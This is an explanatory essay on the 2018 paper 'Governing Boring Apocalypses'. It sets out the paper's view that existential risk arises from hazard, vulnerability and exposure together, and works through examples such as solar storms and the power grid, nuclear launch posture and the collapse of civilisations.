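# Governing Boring Apocalypses: Existential Risk from Ordinary Vulnerabilities and Exposures

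## What the paper argues

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Academic study of these risks took shape in the early 2000s and focused mostly on events that could kill everyone more or less directly, such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics, and artificial intelligence with the wrong goals. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas argued that this focus leaves out much of the danger. They argued that ordinary weaknesses in societies' institutions, infrastructure and customs could also bring humanity to ruin, often slowly and after unspectacular shocks, which they called a boring apocalypse.

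Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas wrote the paper as legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen. Liu, who has degrees in psychology and law, says on his university profile that the paper grew out of his scepticism about "one-hit knock-out" threats. He is more interested in how poor governance can lead to a civilisation's decline, including through rules that governments are putting in place now. Lauta's main research topic, according to his university page, is law and disasters, and the paper takes its central vocabulary from disaster studies. Maas was writing a dissertation at the university on the global governance of AI, supervised by Liu.

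Liu, Lauta and Maas first presented the argument in December 2016, at a conference on catastrophic risk that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) held in Cambridge. The journal *Futures* published the paper in 2018 in a special issue of fifteen papers, many of which, according to CSER, began at the same conference. SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted it in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024). In their note to the reprint, the editors call its approach "now widely adopted", though the examples they point to are other chapters of the same book. Liu, Lauta and Maas returned to the theme in *Apocalypse Now?* (2020), where they drew three lessons from Covid-19, including one about why international law may fall short against such risks.

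### The outcome and the paths to it

The paper starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would suffer, which may be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash personal and terminal, a genocide local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. Liu and colleagues use the labels from Bostrom's 2013 version, which calls the scope of existential risks "pan-generational", because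 future people count among those at risk, and their intensity "crushing".

The two global boxes differ in whether humanity could recover. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. Researchers usually call disasters of that size global catastrophic risks. Anyone who claims that an ordinary weakness could be existential has to show that it could do permanent damage, which is a demanding test.

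Philosophers have since asked whether the definition is precise enough. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to, and compared versions based on lost potential with versions based on lost expected value. Liu and colleagues say they have no particular quarrel with Bostrom's account of which outcomes to avoid. They object to the range of paths towards those outcomes that researchers have explored.

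The definition ranks risks by how bad the outcome is, regardless of how it comes about, so a collapse that takes two centuries fits it as well as one that takes an afternoon. But Liu and colleagues write that much of the literature has looked for discrete events severe enough to cause humanity's demise directly and within a fairly short time. Bostrom's catalogue of sudden extinctions, for example, left out supervolcanoes, loss of biodiversity, the build-up of air pollution and a gradual loss of human fertility because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. That may be true of each one alone, but assessing them separately overlooks the possibility of two or three occurring together in a society already under strain.

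Bostrom allowed for slow endings in one of his four classes of existential risk, the "whimper", in which a technologically transformed successor civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* needs no such civilisation and looks instead to present-day arrangements such as shared infrastructure and weak international institutions. (Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh call the boring apocalypse a "drawn-out whimper" in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to the special issue, but they do not mean Bostrom's whimper.) They agreed that existing research typically concentrates on "knock out" events, and noted that several of the issue's papers objected to this. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, for instance, argued that the greatest environmental danger lies in our ignorance of how human and natural systems, which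 are tightly coupled, behave under several stresses at once.

Blocking one path to existential catastrophe lowers the total risk only by as much as that path contributed to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that spectacular hazards carry a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe this century, and slower, more complex ones another 3%. A perfect defence against the spectacular hazards would cut the total from about 5% to 3%, but people might well believe it had fallen to zero. Liu and colleagues worry about that false sense of security. They add that a simple technical remedy can create a moral hazard, meaning that it weakens the incentive to take further care. Politicians who lack the will for costly reforms can adopt the remedy as a symbol and stop there. Liu and colleagues still regard work on asteroids and pandemics as worthwhile, and in some cases indispensable, but they want researchers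 to study the other paths too.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues describe those other paths using three terms from disaster studies. A hazard is the external source of peril. A vulnerability is a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes humanity more likely to succumb when those systems come under pressure. Exposure is the number, scope and nature of the points where hazard and vulnerability meet. In their shorthand, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", with exposure as the medium between the two.

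"Governing Boring Apocalypses" uses an earthquake to illustrate vulnerability and exposure. Even a major earthquake is a risk only if buildings, or the social and institutional arrangements around them, are liable to fail at that magnitude (vulnerability) and are in an earthquake zone (exposure). The same earthquake is therefore a greater risk to a city of unreinforced brick on a fault line than to a city of well-braced houses there, which has low vulnerability, or to a brick city a thousand kilometres from any fault, which has low exposure.

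This way of dividing up risk is standard among people who work on disasters. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the United Nations office for disaster reduction (UNISDR), treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and normally expresses it as the probability of deaths, injuries or lost capital over a given period. Liu and colleagues borrow these terms but use exposure more broadly. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, exposure is the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in hazard-prone places, all of which can be counted. Liu and colleagues mean any point at which a hazard can reach a weakness, which is harder to count. The broader meaning suits dangers that reach the whole planet, because everybody then lives in a hazard-prone place and location no longer distinguishes who is exposed.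 However, it also makes the line between exposure and vulnerability harder to draw.

They put the relation in a formula:

Existential Risk = Hazard * Vulnerability * Exposure

In a note, Liu and colleagues caution readers not to take this as a mathematically valid equation, since it only expresses how several variables relate. Nobody has units for global vulnerability, and the paper doesn't show that doubling it would double the risk. The multiplication sign means that removing any one factor entirely removes the risk, so the risk can be lowered by reducing any of the three. This matters to them because law and policy can do little about a volcano but a good deal about what people build around it.

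### Three places for the existential quality

The formula so far leaves open what makes a given risk *existential*, as opposed to merely bad. Liu and colleagues answer by attaching the adjective to each factor in turn. Start with the hazard:

Existential Risk = Existential Hazard * Vulnerability * Exposure

The field already studies this case. The hazard is so large that it would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe in societies more or less as they are. Vulnerability and exposure still matter, but usually less than the hazard. Researchers have tended to treat vulnerabilities as aggravating factors that decide borderline cases, where a well-functioning society survives a hazard that would have destroyed a weaker one. A supervolcanic eruption that dims the sun for years is a plausible example, since stored food, alternative food sources and refuges could determine whether enough people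 survive.

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" grants that for a few hazards, reducing vulnerability or exposure would not play even a supporting part. Its examples are the shutdown of a computer simulation we turn out to be living in, and a high-energy physics experiment that makes the region around Earth uninhabitable. Bostrom had described one version of the physics case. If the vacuum of space is only metastable, an accelerator experiment might tip it into a lower-energy state, and a bubble of destruction would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. He added that this seems impossible on our best current theories. If it did happen, neither better institutions nor a stockpile of grain would help anyone, so the only way to manage such a hazard is to prevent it.

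Now move the adjective:

Existential Risk = Hazard * Existential Vulnerability * Exposure

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" argues that an ordinary hazard can lead to catastrophe, with most of the damage due to a weakness in the system it hits. One of the paper's examples is the world's dependence on a few species of staple crop. A new crop disease that would be a nuisance to a farming system with many different crops and varieties could threaten a large part of the food supply at once if farms everywhere grew nearly the same thing.

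Or the quality may lie in the points of contact:

Existential Risk = Hazard * Vulnerability * Existential Exposure

Here Liu and colleagues have in mind common global infrastructures such as the internet and the energy markets. They prefer to class these as exposures because such networks give a hazard new ways to reach distant weaknesses, so a failure that would once have stayed local can spread. They join the last two formulas with "and/or", so an extreme vulnerability and an extreme exposure may occur together, and the real cases they have in mind would probably combine the two. They also sort both vulnerabilities and exposures into four categories, according to whether each is inherent in our existence, arises from inaction or an indirect link, arises from careless action or a direct link, or is there on purpose.

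The last two formulas lead to the paper's central claim that an existential hazard is sufficient but not necessary for an existential outcome. Such an outcome can also occur when every hazard involved is minor, if vulnerability or exposure is great enough.

Liu and colleagues say that even a badly weakened and highly exposed system needs some outside hazard to set off a catastrophe. That hazard may be trivial or go unnoticed, and they think it would quite probably be a large number of small events. They therefore claim that weaknesses do more than make big disasters worse, but not that weaknesses alone can destroy us.

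This also shows that the three formulas are less alike than they look. In the extreme case, an existential hazard can cause a catastrophe almost regardless of the other factors, whereas an existential vulnerability always needs a hazard. It is fairly clear what makes a hazard existential (it would be enough by itself), but the paper gives no matching threshold for vulnerabilities or exposures. The natural reading is that a vulnerability is existential when common shocks would be enough to set off the catastrophe. On that reading, the label assumes that such vulnerabilities are possible, which needs a separate argument.

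### The argument in steps

Liu and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a list of premises. Put into that form, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The aim is to avoid certain outcomes, namely human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, by whatever path they might come.
2. Apart from a few overwhelming hazards, the danger of such an outcome depends on hazard, vulnerability and exposure together.
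3. Research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards that would be enough on their own.
4. A minor shock to a fragile global system can end in an existential outcome.
5. An existential hazard is therefore sufficient for an existential outcome but not necessary.
6. So a programme that deals only with existential hazards leaves some paths to the outcome open, and research and policy should take in vulnerability and exposure as well.

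The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Without it, the second premise would still imply that sturdier societies would survive large disasters more often. But that is advice on how to withstand existential hazards, and most people who study them would accept it without feeling that their field had missed much. Only the fourth premise adds new ways for an existential catastrophe to happen. The paper supports it mainly with historical writing on the collapse of past civilisations, where small outside shocks seem to have brought down systems that were already fragile.

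An "existential outcome" in that premise has to meet Bostrom's full definition. A global collapse from which people rebuild after a few centuries would be worse than any catastrophe on record, but it would still count as endurable under his definition. Liu and colleagues are careful to say only that civilisational collapse "may trigger or possibly instantiate" an existential outcome. The premise therefore has to cover two steps, from the minor shock to the collapse and from the collapse to a permanent loss.

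The paper also makes two claims that go beyond the six steps. The first is that boring apocalypses "may well prove to be the more endemic and problematic" kind. The premise is only that such a path exists, and it could still be too improbable to justify spending money on, so this claim requires some estimate of how often minor shocks meet sufficiently fragile systems. The second is that concentrating on direct hazards might make humanity *more* susceptible by indirect routes. That would take evidence about how governments and researchers behave, for example that visible success against one danger draws effort away from the rest. The paper presents this claim as a "paradoxical potential", and the case for attending to vulnerability and exposure does not depend on it.

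## How to sort vulnerabilities and exposures

Almost any feature of a society can look like a weakness if someone imagines the right shock, so researchers need a way to sort vulnerabilities and exposures. Liu and colleagues sort them by origin. They call those that come simply from being human and living on Earth ontological, and they tie the other three kinds of vulnerability to legal concepts. Passive vulnerabilities come from omission, or failing to act; active ones come from negligence, or acting without proper care to prevent foreseeable harm; and intentional ones come from acting with a known purpose.

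Exposures have four matching categories, except that indirect and direct links replace omission and negligence. In both cases, people made an arrangement for another purpose and it opened a path for a hazard. The link is direct if the exposure follows straight from the arrangement, and indirect if it arises through more complex interactions with other systems.

The middle categories have subdivisions. Passive and active vulnerabilities can be built (in technology and infrastructure), institutional (top-down failures of direction and coordination) or cultural (bottom-up customs and attitudes). Indirect and direct exposures are divided by whether they first put society or the natural environment at risk. The table shows the whole scheme, with examples from the paper.

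| Origin | Vulnerabilities | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Need for steady food, water and air; ageing | Asteroids and other events in space; supervolcanoes |
| Passive (omission) / indirect link | Built: no asteroid defence. Institutional: no effective global institutions. Cultural: public dismissal of disaster scenarios | Society: AI; synthetic biology. Nature: extreme climate change; overfishing |
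| Active (negligence) / direct link | Built: centralised, uniform power grids; security flaws in widely used chips. Institutional: perverse incentives that block coordination. Cultural: distrust of authorities that hampers disaster response | Society: war; sending messages to alien civilisations. Nature: deforestation; local ecosystem collapse |
| Intentional | Nuclear forces ready to launch on warning; software flaws that intelligence services keep secret | Nuclear and biological weapons kept for deterrence |

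Liu and colleagues treat the ontological row as a residual category and want to keep it small. They count an exposure as ontological when humanity cannot currently reduce it, so the row's contents change with technology.

### From tables to steps

The paper gives tables and examples but no instructions for applying them to a new case. Its definitions suggest the following order of work.

1. Name the outcome feared, and say why it would be permanent.
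2. Name the hazard, and ask whether it would be enough on its own.
3. List what would break.
4. List the ways in which the hazard reaches the things that would break.
5. Ask whether each weakness comes from omission, negligence or intention, or just from existing. For each exposure, ask how direct the link is.
6. Read off how far law can reach it. According to Liu and colleagues, this increases down the table of vulnerabilities, from almost nothing in the ontological row.

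### A solar storm and the power grid

Liu and colleagues mention in passing that centralised, homogeneous electricity grids make society vulnerable to solar flares. Engineers and economists have since studied the danger in enough detail that all six steps can be applied to it.

An existential outcome would have to be much worse than a blackout. It would be something like a loss of electricity across much of the world, lasting so long that food and water supplies failed and societies never recovered. Current estimates are far below that. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) models the effects of severe storms on the United States. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported the results as published in 2026. A storm of a strength expected once in 250 years would cut off power to up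 to 5 million Americans, roughly 1.5% of the population, and cost $1.81 billion a day. Oughton and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound, because the model covers only overheating transformers and leaves out voltage collapse, cascading failures and the time needed to restore power. But anyone who fears an existential outcome still has to explain how the damage from a storm would lead to one.

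The hazard is an eruption of plasma and magnetic field from the Sun. When it disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, the changing field induces electric fields in the ground, which drive nearly direct currents through long power lines. The Carrington Event of 1859, the usual benchmark for an extreme storm, happened before there were any power grids to damage. The danger has grown since then because of what people have built, so this is a case where vulnerability and exposure matter more than the hazard.

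The high-voltage transformer breaks first. Its core is designed for alternating current, and a nearly direct current can saturate it. The transformer then overheats and disturbs the voltage of the surrounding grid. Most modern transformers have safety systems that disconnect them before they are damaged, according to Europhysics News (2025), but the disconnections can cause cascading failures. Something like this happened in Quebec in 1989, when protective systems tripped, the grid collapsed, and six million people lost power for nine hours. Replacing a damaged transformer can take from days to more than a year. A storm can also leave a grid weaker against the next hazard, because it can age transformers prematurely and so reduce the grid's capacity for months or years, as Space.com explained in *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids*.

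The storm reaches the transformers through the lines. How much current flows depends on the network's voltage, layout, length and direction, according to *Brace for Impact* (2025), a review of how infrastructure operators prepared for the 2024 peak in solar activity. Latitude and geology matter too. Oughton and colleagues separately calculate exposure, the current that reaches each transformer, and vulnerability, the chance that a transformer of a given age and design fails at that current. They found the greatest exposure in the northern states, especially around the Great Lakes and in the Northeast. Small changes in a transformer's configuration, grounding or age could greatly change the local probability of failure, which suggests that the American grid is less uniform than the example in "Governing Boring Apocalypses" implies. Their map is rough, however. They extrapolated the 250-year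 storm from 39 years of records, and the correlation between their simulated currents and measurements from a May 2024 storm ranged from 0.02 to 0.70 across sites.

By origin, living near an active star is an ontological exposure. Long, interconnected lines are an indirect exposure, because utilities built them to move electricity and exposed the grid to geomagnetic storms as a side effect. Fragile transformers look like negligence, at least since 1989, when the harm became plainly foreseeable. Missing forecasts, monitors and current-blocking devices are omissions, and some may be costly. *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (Bor, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a Carrington-scale storm could cost Britain up to £15.9 billion without forecasting, but £0.9 billion with better forecasting.

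Law can't prevent solar storms, but it already covers the transformers they can damage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the grid. In 2014 it set 75 amperes per phase as the current at which a transformer needs a thermal assessment, according to *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026). NERC also requires American grid owners and operators to report data on geomagnetic disturbances, and it answers to regulators in the United States and Canada, according to Olson (2026). These ordinary administrative rules don't make transformers sturdier by themselves, but they make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know about the risk.

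The list of what breaks is useful beyond solar storms, because an analyst who started from solar storms would miss other hazards that could do more damage to the power grid. Bor and colleagues ran ten hazards through a single model of the American transmission network. A 250-year solar storm caused about $2 billion a day in lost economic output, compared with $4.93 billion for tornadoes and $3.59 billion for floods. Freezing rain combined with high winds caused losses of $85 billion a day and affected 237 million people, though Bor and colleagues treat that scenario as an upper-bound stress test because their data on it were coarse.

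### Weaknesses that people choose

Liu and colleagues argue that some weaknesses are there by design, unlike the grid's vulnerability to solar storms. Their main example is the American nuclear posture, which concentrates launch authority in few hands and allows a launch on warning, meaning before any enemy missile has landed, based on warning systems that can be wrong. This raises the risk of an accidental nuclear war. Governments accept the risk because they want forces that can respond quickly and that an enemy will fear. Liu and colleagues quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who said that if deterrence "were really stable … it would cease to deter". They also cite a 1995 US Strategic Command document, which recommended that some elements of the force should appear potentially out of control, since an adversary's fear makes deterrence work.

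A solar storm tested a posture of this kind on 23 May 1967, when radio emissions from the Sun disrupted all three of the American radar sites that watched the far north for Soviet missiles. Commanders thought the Soviet Union was jamming the radars, which they would have considered an act of war, and put additional forces on a "ready to launch" status. CU Boulder's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) describes how military solar forecasters explained the disruption, apparently in time to stop the aircraft from taking off. A catalogue of hazards would list both this case and the previous one under "solar storm", but almost every other answer in the procedure is different. The feared outcome was nuclear war, the weak point was commanders' interpretation of a radar failure, and the hazard reached it as radio emissions within minutes, some 40 hours before the geomagnetic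 storm began.

The paper's example of an intentional exposure is New Orleans, which lies on the Mississippi between the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Pontchartrain. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, some people argued that abandoning the city for good was the most reasonable course. The US government instead gave residents incentives to return and spent billions on reconstruction, knowing that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues do not blame anyone for this. People also stay in Tehran, Kathmandu and San Francisco for legitimate reasons of history, identity and livelihood. Liu and colleagues use the example to show that societies often decide on grounds other than survival. It is an analogy, since losing one city is not an existential outcome.

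These two cases fit the word "intentional" only loosely. In the table, the word covers only arrangements made precisely for the purpose of exposure, and people did not rebuild New Orleans in order to expose it to floods. In the text, Liu and colleagues widen the category to exposures that exist "knowingly or recklessly". The nuclear posture fits the strict definition better because, in Boulding's view, some danger of accident contributes to deterrence.

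They also complicate the sixth step. A president could change a launch posture by order, while rebuilding a grid takes decades, so in that sense law and policy can do more about intentional weaknesses. But someone wants to keep an intentional weakness, and often that person has the power to remove it. NERC can impose a standard on a utility, but no regulator has authority over a nuclear state. The gradient is therefore a reasonable guide to what a willing government could change, but a poor predictor of what governments are likely to change.

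### When one thing has several places

Some items fall into more than one category. The paper classes AI as a hazard, as an intentional vulnerability (misaligned, "apocalyptic" AI) and as an indirect exposure. Calling misaligned AI an intentional vulnerability is odd on the paper's own definitions, because a developer who builds a misaligned system by accident has been negligent. Climate change is an active institutional vulnerability in the text and an indirect exposure in the table. Competition that pushes everyone towards results nobody wants, which the paper calls "Moloch" after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, is also listed as both a vulnerability and an exposure.

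Shared infrastructure poses the same problem. Liu and colleagues list power grids and flawed computer chips as vulnerabilities, but the internet and energy markets as exposures. The solar storm example suggests that both labels can be right, because "the grid" includes both the transformer that overheats, which is a vulnerability, and the line that carries the current to it, which is an exposure. Much of the double listing comes from sorting whole things, such as AI or the grid, when the categories describe a thing's role in a particular disaster. Analysts will have this problem less often if they name the hazard first and then specify exactly what fails.

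Liu and colleagues admit that the line between active and passive institutional vulnerability is thin, and suggest that recklessness can mark the difference. Failing to coordinate on a known risk such as climate change counts as active, while being unwilling to fund research into unknown risks counts as passive. But refusing to look for unknown risks can also be reckless. They also use recklessness to widen the category of intentional exposure, so the term marks two different boundaries. Similarly, the lack of current-blocking devices in a power grid can be classed as an omission, because nobody installed them, or as negligence, because somebody built a grid that needed them.

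The overlap between categories does little harm when working through a single case. Whichever label the missing devices get, the remedy is to install them, and considering the grid under two headings may reveal a remedy that the analyst would miss under one. But adding up the entries can't show whether most existential vulnerabilities are active or where money should go, because the totals depend on how finely the analyst divides the items and how often each one appears. The overlap also matters when a lawyer wants to assign responsibility, because the tables can't settle whether a failure was an "omission" or "negligence", and that choice can decide whether anyone is liable. Legal systems commonly punish careless action more readily than a failure to act, for which liability usually requires a prior duty.

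### Does exposure do any work?

A more basic objection is that exposure doesn't help distinguish between dangers of this size. If a hazard threatens all of humanity, everyone is exposed by definition, so only hazard and vulnerability can explain why one risk is greater than another.

Nathaniel Cooke (2024) answers this objection in an introduction to disaster studies on the Effective Altruism Forum. He first replies that the premise is sometimes false. People can insulate a group from some hazards, for example in a refuge on a remote island, and we need the idea of exposure to see the value of doing so. He then turns to hazards that would reach everyone, such as a malevolent superintelligent AI. Humanity was not exposed to such an AI before it existed, so one should ask how it came about and at which points someone could have stopped it.

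The first reply is sound within its limits, though a sceptic could say that a few refuges hardly justify a third of the framework. The second is a less convincing defence of exposure, because how a hazard came to exist is a good question about the hazard itself, and one can ask it without the concept of exposure. Liu and colleagues also blur the distinction between hazard and exposure when they class high-energy physics experiments as exposures because people actively decide to conduct them.

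The power grid provides a better answer. A solar storm reaches the whole planet, and in that sense everyone is exposed, but the current it drives through a transformer varies greatly with latitude, geology and the direction of the lines. Exposure therefore still varies when it is measured for the systems people depend on instead of by counting people, which fits the broad meaning Liu and colleagues give the term. The objection does hold when exposure is measured by counting people, and for a hazard such as vacuum decay, which would destroy every system and every person.

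Cooke concedes that the framework has "areas of overlap" and isn't a coherent system built from first principles. He adds people's capacity to cope and their response to the event, which can make matters better or worse. Both factors are common in disaster studies. Liu and colleagues don't treat either as a separate category, and they class a lack of capacity as a passive vulnerability.

### A classification by systems and spread

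*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), published in the same issue of *Futures*, instead sorts catastrophes by the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the human failure to prevent or mitigate it. Critical systems range from physical and biogeochemical systems, through cells and bodies, to ecosystems and technologies. Failures spread through natural processes such as winds and ocean currents, through human networks, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. Human failures to prevent or mitigate a catastrophe occur at levels from the individual to the international. In the paper's asteroid example, people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight undermines the food system.

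Avin and colleagues put eight scenarios into a grid of systems and spread mechanisms. The grid shows that asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could each block sunlight and cause mass starvation, so a food supply that doesn't need the Sun would help against all three. Avin and colleagues left human failures out of the grid because including them would split every scenario into many smaller ones. For example, a pandemic that follows poor veterinary surveillance calls for different policies from one that follows a laboratory leak. Liu and colleagues sort mostly by this third dimension, human failures. In a note, they call the other scheme elegant and leave it to others to compare the two.

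Both schemes have overlapping categories, as Avin and colleagues also acknowledge. Avin and colleagues chose many of their categories to match academic disciplines, so that a government facing a new threat could see which experts to call. Liu and colleagues sort by kinds of human conduct, which is more useful to someone drafting a rule. But Avin and colleagues also ask how a failure spreads, which is easy to overlook when using the vulnerability and exposure taxonomies. They note that the failure of a critical system in one region, such as a regional crop failure, falls far short of a global catastrophe unless something spreads it. For the solar storm, the American estimates cover one country and stop at the first round of failed substations. An analyst could fill in every row of the vulnerability and exposure tables for that storm without explaining how a blackout in the Great Lakes would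 become a global disaster.

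## Whether ordinary weaknesses can end in catastrophe, and where to intervene

Liu and colleagues claim that a minor shock can end in an existential outcome, and they support this mainly with three popular books about the collapse of past civilisations.

The geographer Jared Diamond describes collapse as a process that can be slow and have many interacting causes. The historian Niall Ferguson sees civilisations as complex systems that can look stable for a long time until a slight disturbance tips them into crisis, and he rejects the traditional view that they rise and decline in a slow, regular cycle. The writer Ronald Wright also thinks that civilisations often fall suddenly. He argues that once a society demands everything its land and water can supply, it has no margin left for ordinary natural fluctuations.

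These accounts differ on how quickly societies collapse, although Liu and colleagues use all of them to argue that past collapses were "boring". The accounts are compatible if weakness builds up slowly and the failure itself is quick, but then only the build-up is boring. The claim about minor shocks depends on something like this, because a trivial event can destroy only a society that is already fragile.

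The paper also doesn't work through any single collapse, so readers can't check whether the final shock was really small. Books about collapse tend to select societies that fell, but measuring how dangerous fragility is would require also counting the fragile societies that survived similar shocks. The paper estimates no probabilities. Most importantly, the collapses were regional, and people survived them. The histories therefore give some support to the claim that a minor shock can lead to a collapse, but almost none to the claim that a collapse can lead to a permanent loss for humanity.

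### One connected system

Liu and colleagues reply that once-isolated civilisations have now merged, so the factors that used to cause limited collapses could combine to cause an existential one. When a regional society fell, its neighbours could take in refugees and preserve crops and techniques, but a worldwide society has no neighbours to do this.

Connection also protects people, because a country whose harvest fails can import grain. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, who study complex systems, illustrate both effects with a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are all tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Their owner would see fewer accidents and might conclude that the ladders had become safer. Similarly, we learn little about how the world economy would cope with a large shock by watching it easily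 absorb a long run of small ones.

Two trends make it harder to recover from a disaster. The world's food depends on a few staple crops and, increasingly, on a few companies and exporting countries. People also depend on technical systems that nobody fully understands, and they lose older, simpler methods that they no longer use. Both trends raise output in normal times. Spare capacity costs a company money every year, but most of its benefit in a disaster would go to others, so companies tend to keep too little.

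### How a small shock grows

*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) reviews a recent framework that describes the spread of failure more closely. Its four parts are hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. Hazard and vulnerability mean much the same as before, though many hazards, such as nuclear weapons, arise within the global system. Amplification occurs when a shock grows into a catastrophe much larger than its direct effect. Latent risk is danger that present activities create but that stays dormant until conditions change.

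A ball resting in a valley gives a rough picture of amplification. Small shocks push the ball up the slope and it rolls back. If the shock is large enough, or the valley shallow enough, the ball goes over the ridge and rolls down the other side without another push. The outcome is existential only if the valley on the other side is so deep that the ball never gets out.

In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. A small accident had large effects, but salvage crews freed the ship within a week and trade recovered. In other cases, people's reactions make a disruption worse. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their citizens, and the restrictions usually raise world prices further.

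The most useful evidence identifies where amplification could happen. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2021 study in which Mani, Tzachor and Cole looked for "pinch points", where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems cluster near volcanoes. They argued that an eruption there could cause global damage even if it were far smaller than a supervolcano's. Other researchers can check this claim because it specifies what would break and what depends on it, but it covers only the step from a local shock to a global one.

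In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) makes the bolder claim that a certain type of complexity leads to fragility, and that fragility may be inevitable. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Manheim regards this as an example of Bostrom's "vulnerable world", in which some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation very likely by default.

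Liu and colleagues claim only that the path exists, so they don't need anything so strong. The hypothesis would also fail if societies added backups and repairs as fast as they added fragility, which richer societies can better afford. Even if collapse were certain, it could be temporary.

### Whether a collapse would last

Humanity has so far recovered from every catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani found only two events that may have killed a tenth of the people alive at the time: the Black Death and a much-disputed population crash linked to the eruption of Mount Toba. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at most 5.4%.

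A future collapse could be harder to recover from, which makes latent risk important. The first industrial societies grew on coal and oil that lay near the surface, and most of those deposits are gone. Without industrial farming, the Earth would feed far fewer people. Survivors might live in scattered groups too small for the cooperation they need, and a later hazard that an advanced society could easily have handled might kill them. Humanity could therefore go extinct even if the original catastrophe left most of the planet habitable.

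On the other hand, survivors would inherit refined metal, domesticated crops and books, advantages that the first industrial societies had to create for themselves. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) calls the likelihood that a collapse would be permanent "an open and important question". The premise that ordinary weaknesses can end in existential catastrophe is therefore plausible but unproven, and its weakest part is the assumption that a collapse could be permanent.

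### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a way to see how much an ordinary weakness could matter before anyone settles that question. They divide humanity's defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. For any given risk, the probability of extinction is

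p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. To cover existential risk as a whole, e would also have to include a permanent collapse that left some people alive.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three chances are 10%, 20% and 5%. Their product is 0.1%, or one in a thousand. Now suppose that governments come to distrust one another, so they make fewer agreements to prevent disasters, respond to them more slowly, and share less food afterwards. If this raises each chance by half, to 15%, 30% and 7.5%, the product rises to about 0.34%. The distrust has more than tripled the risk without directly killing anyone.

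The tripling comes from multiplying 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, so it depends on the weakness affecting all three layers equally, but not on the invented starting figures. If the weakness affected only one layer, the risk would rise to 0.15%. A chance that is already close to 100% also can't rise by half. For example, a large asteroid strike would almost certainly have global effects whatever governments did. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between layers. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment.

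"Governing Boring Apocalypses" calls weaknesses of this kind underlying risk factors. It uses an example from aviation to show how one disaster can disable the defences against another. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened after a terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another. Congestion there prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two collided on the runway.

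The calculation supports the modest part of the case for studying vulnerability, that weak societies are more likely to succumb to dangers of all sorts, but it doesn't show that a *minor* shock could be enough. Minor shocks get past prevention all the time, so the risk of a boring apocalypse depends on whether g and e are more than negligible. The Suez blockage and the volcanic pinch points are relevant to g, and the arguments about fossil fuels and small populations to e, but nobody has good estimates of either number.

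### Adaptation, law and symbolic safety

Liu and colleagues use "mitigation" for averting or weakening a hazard and "adaptation" for making society less susceptible to it. If weaknesses as well as hazards can be existential, governments have a reason to adapt now while they continue to work on the hazards. If only overwhelming hazards could end humanity, making society sturdier would seem pointless, and adaptation would mean whatever survivors did afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that adaptation may even be preferable to mitigation, partly because structural weaknesses are so complex.

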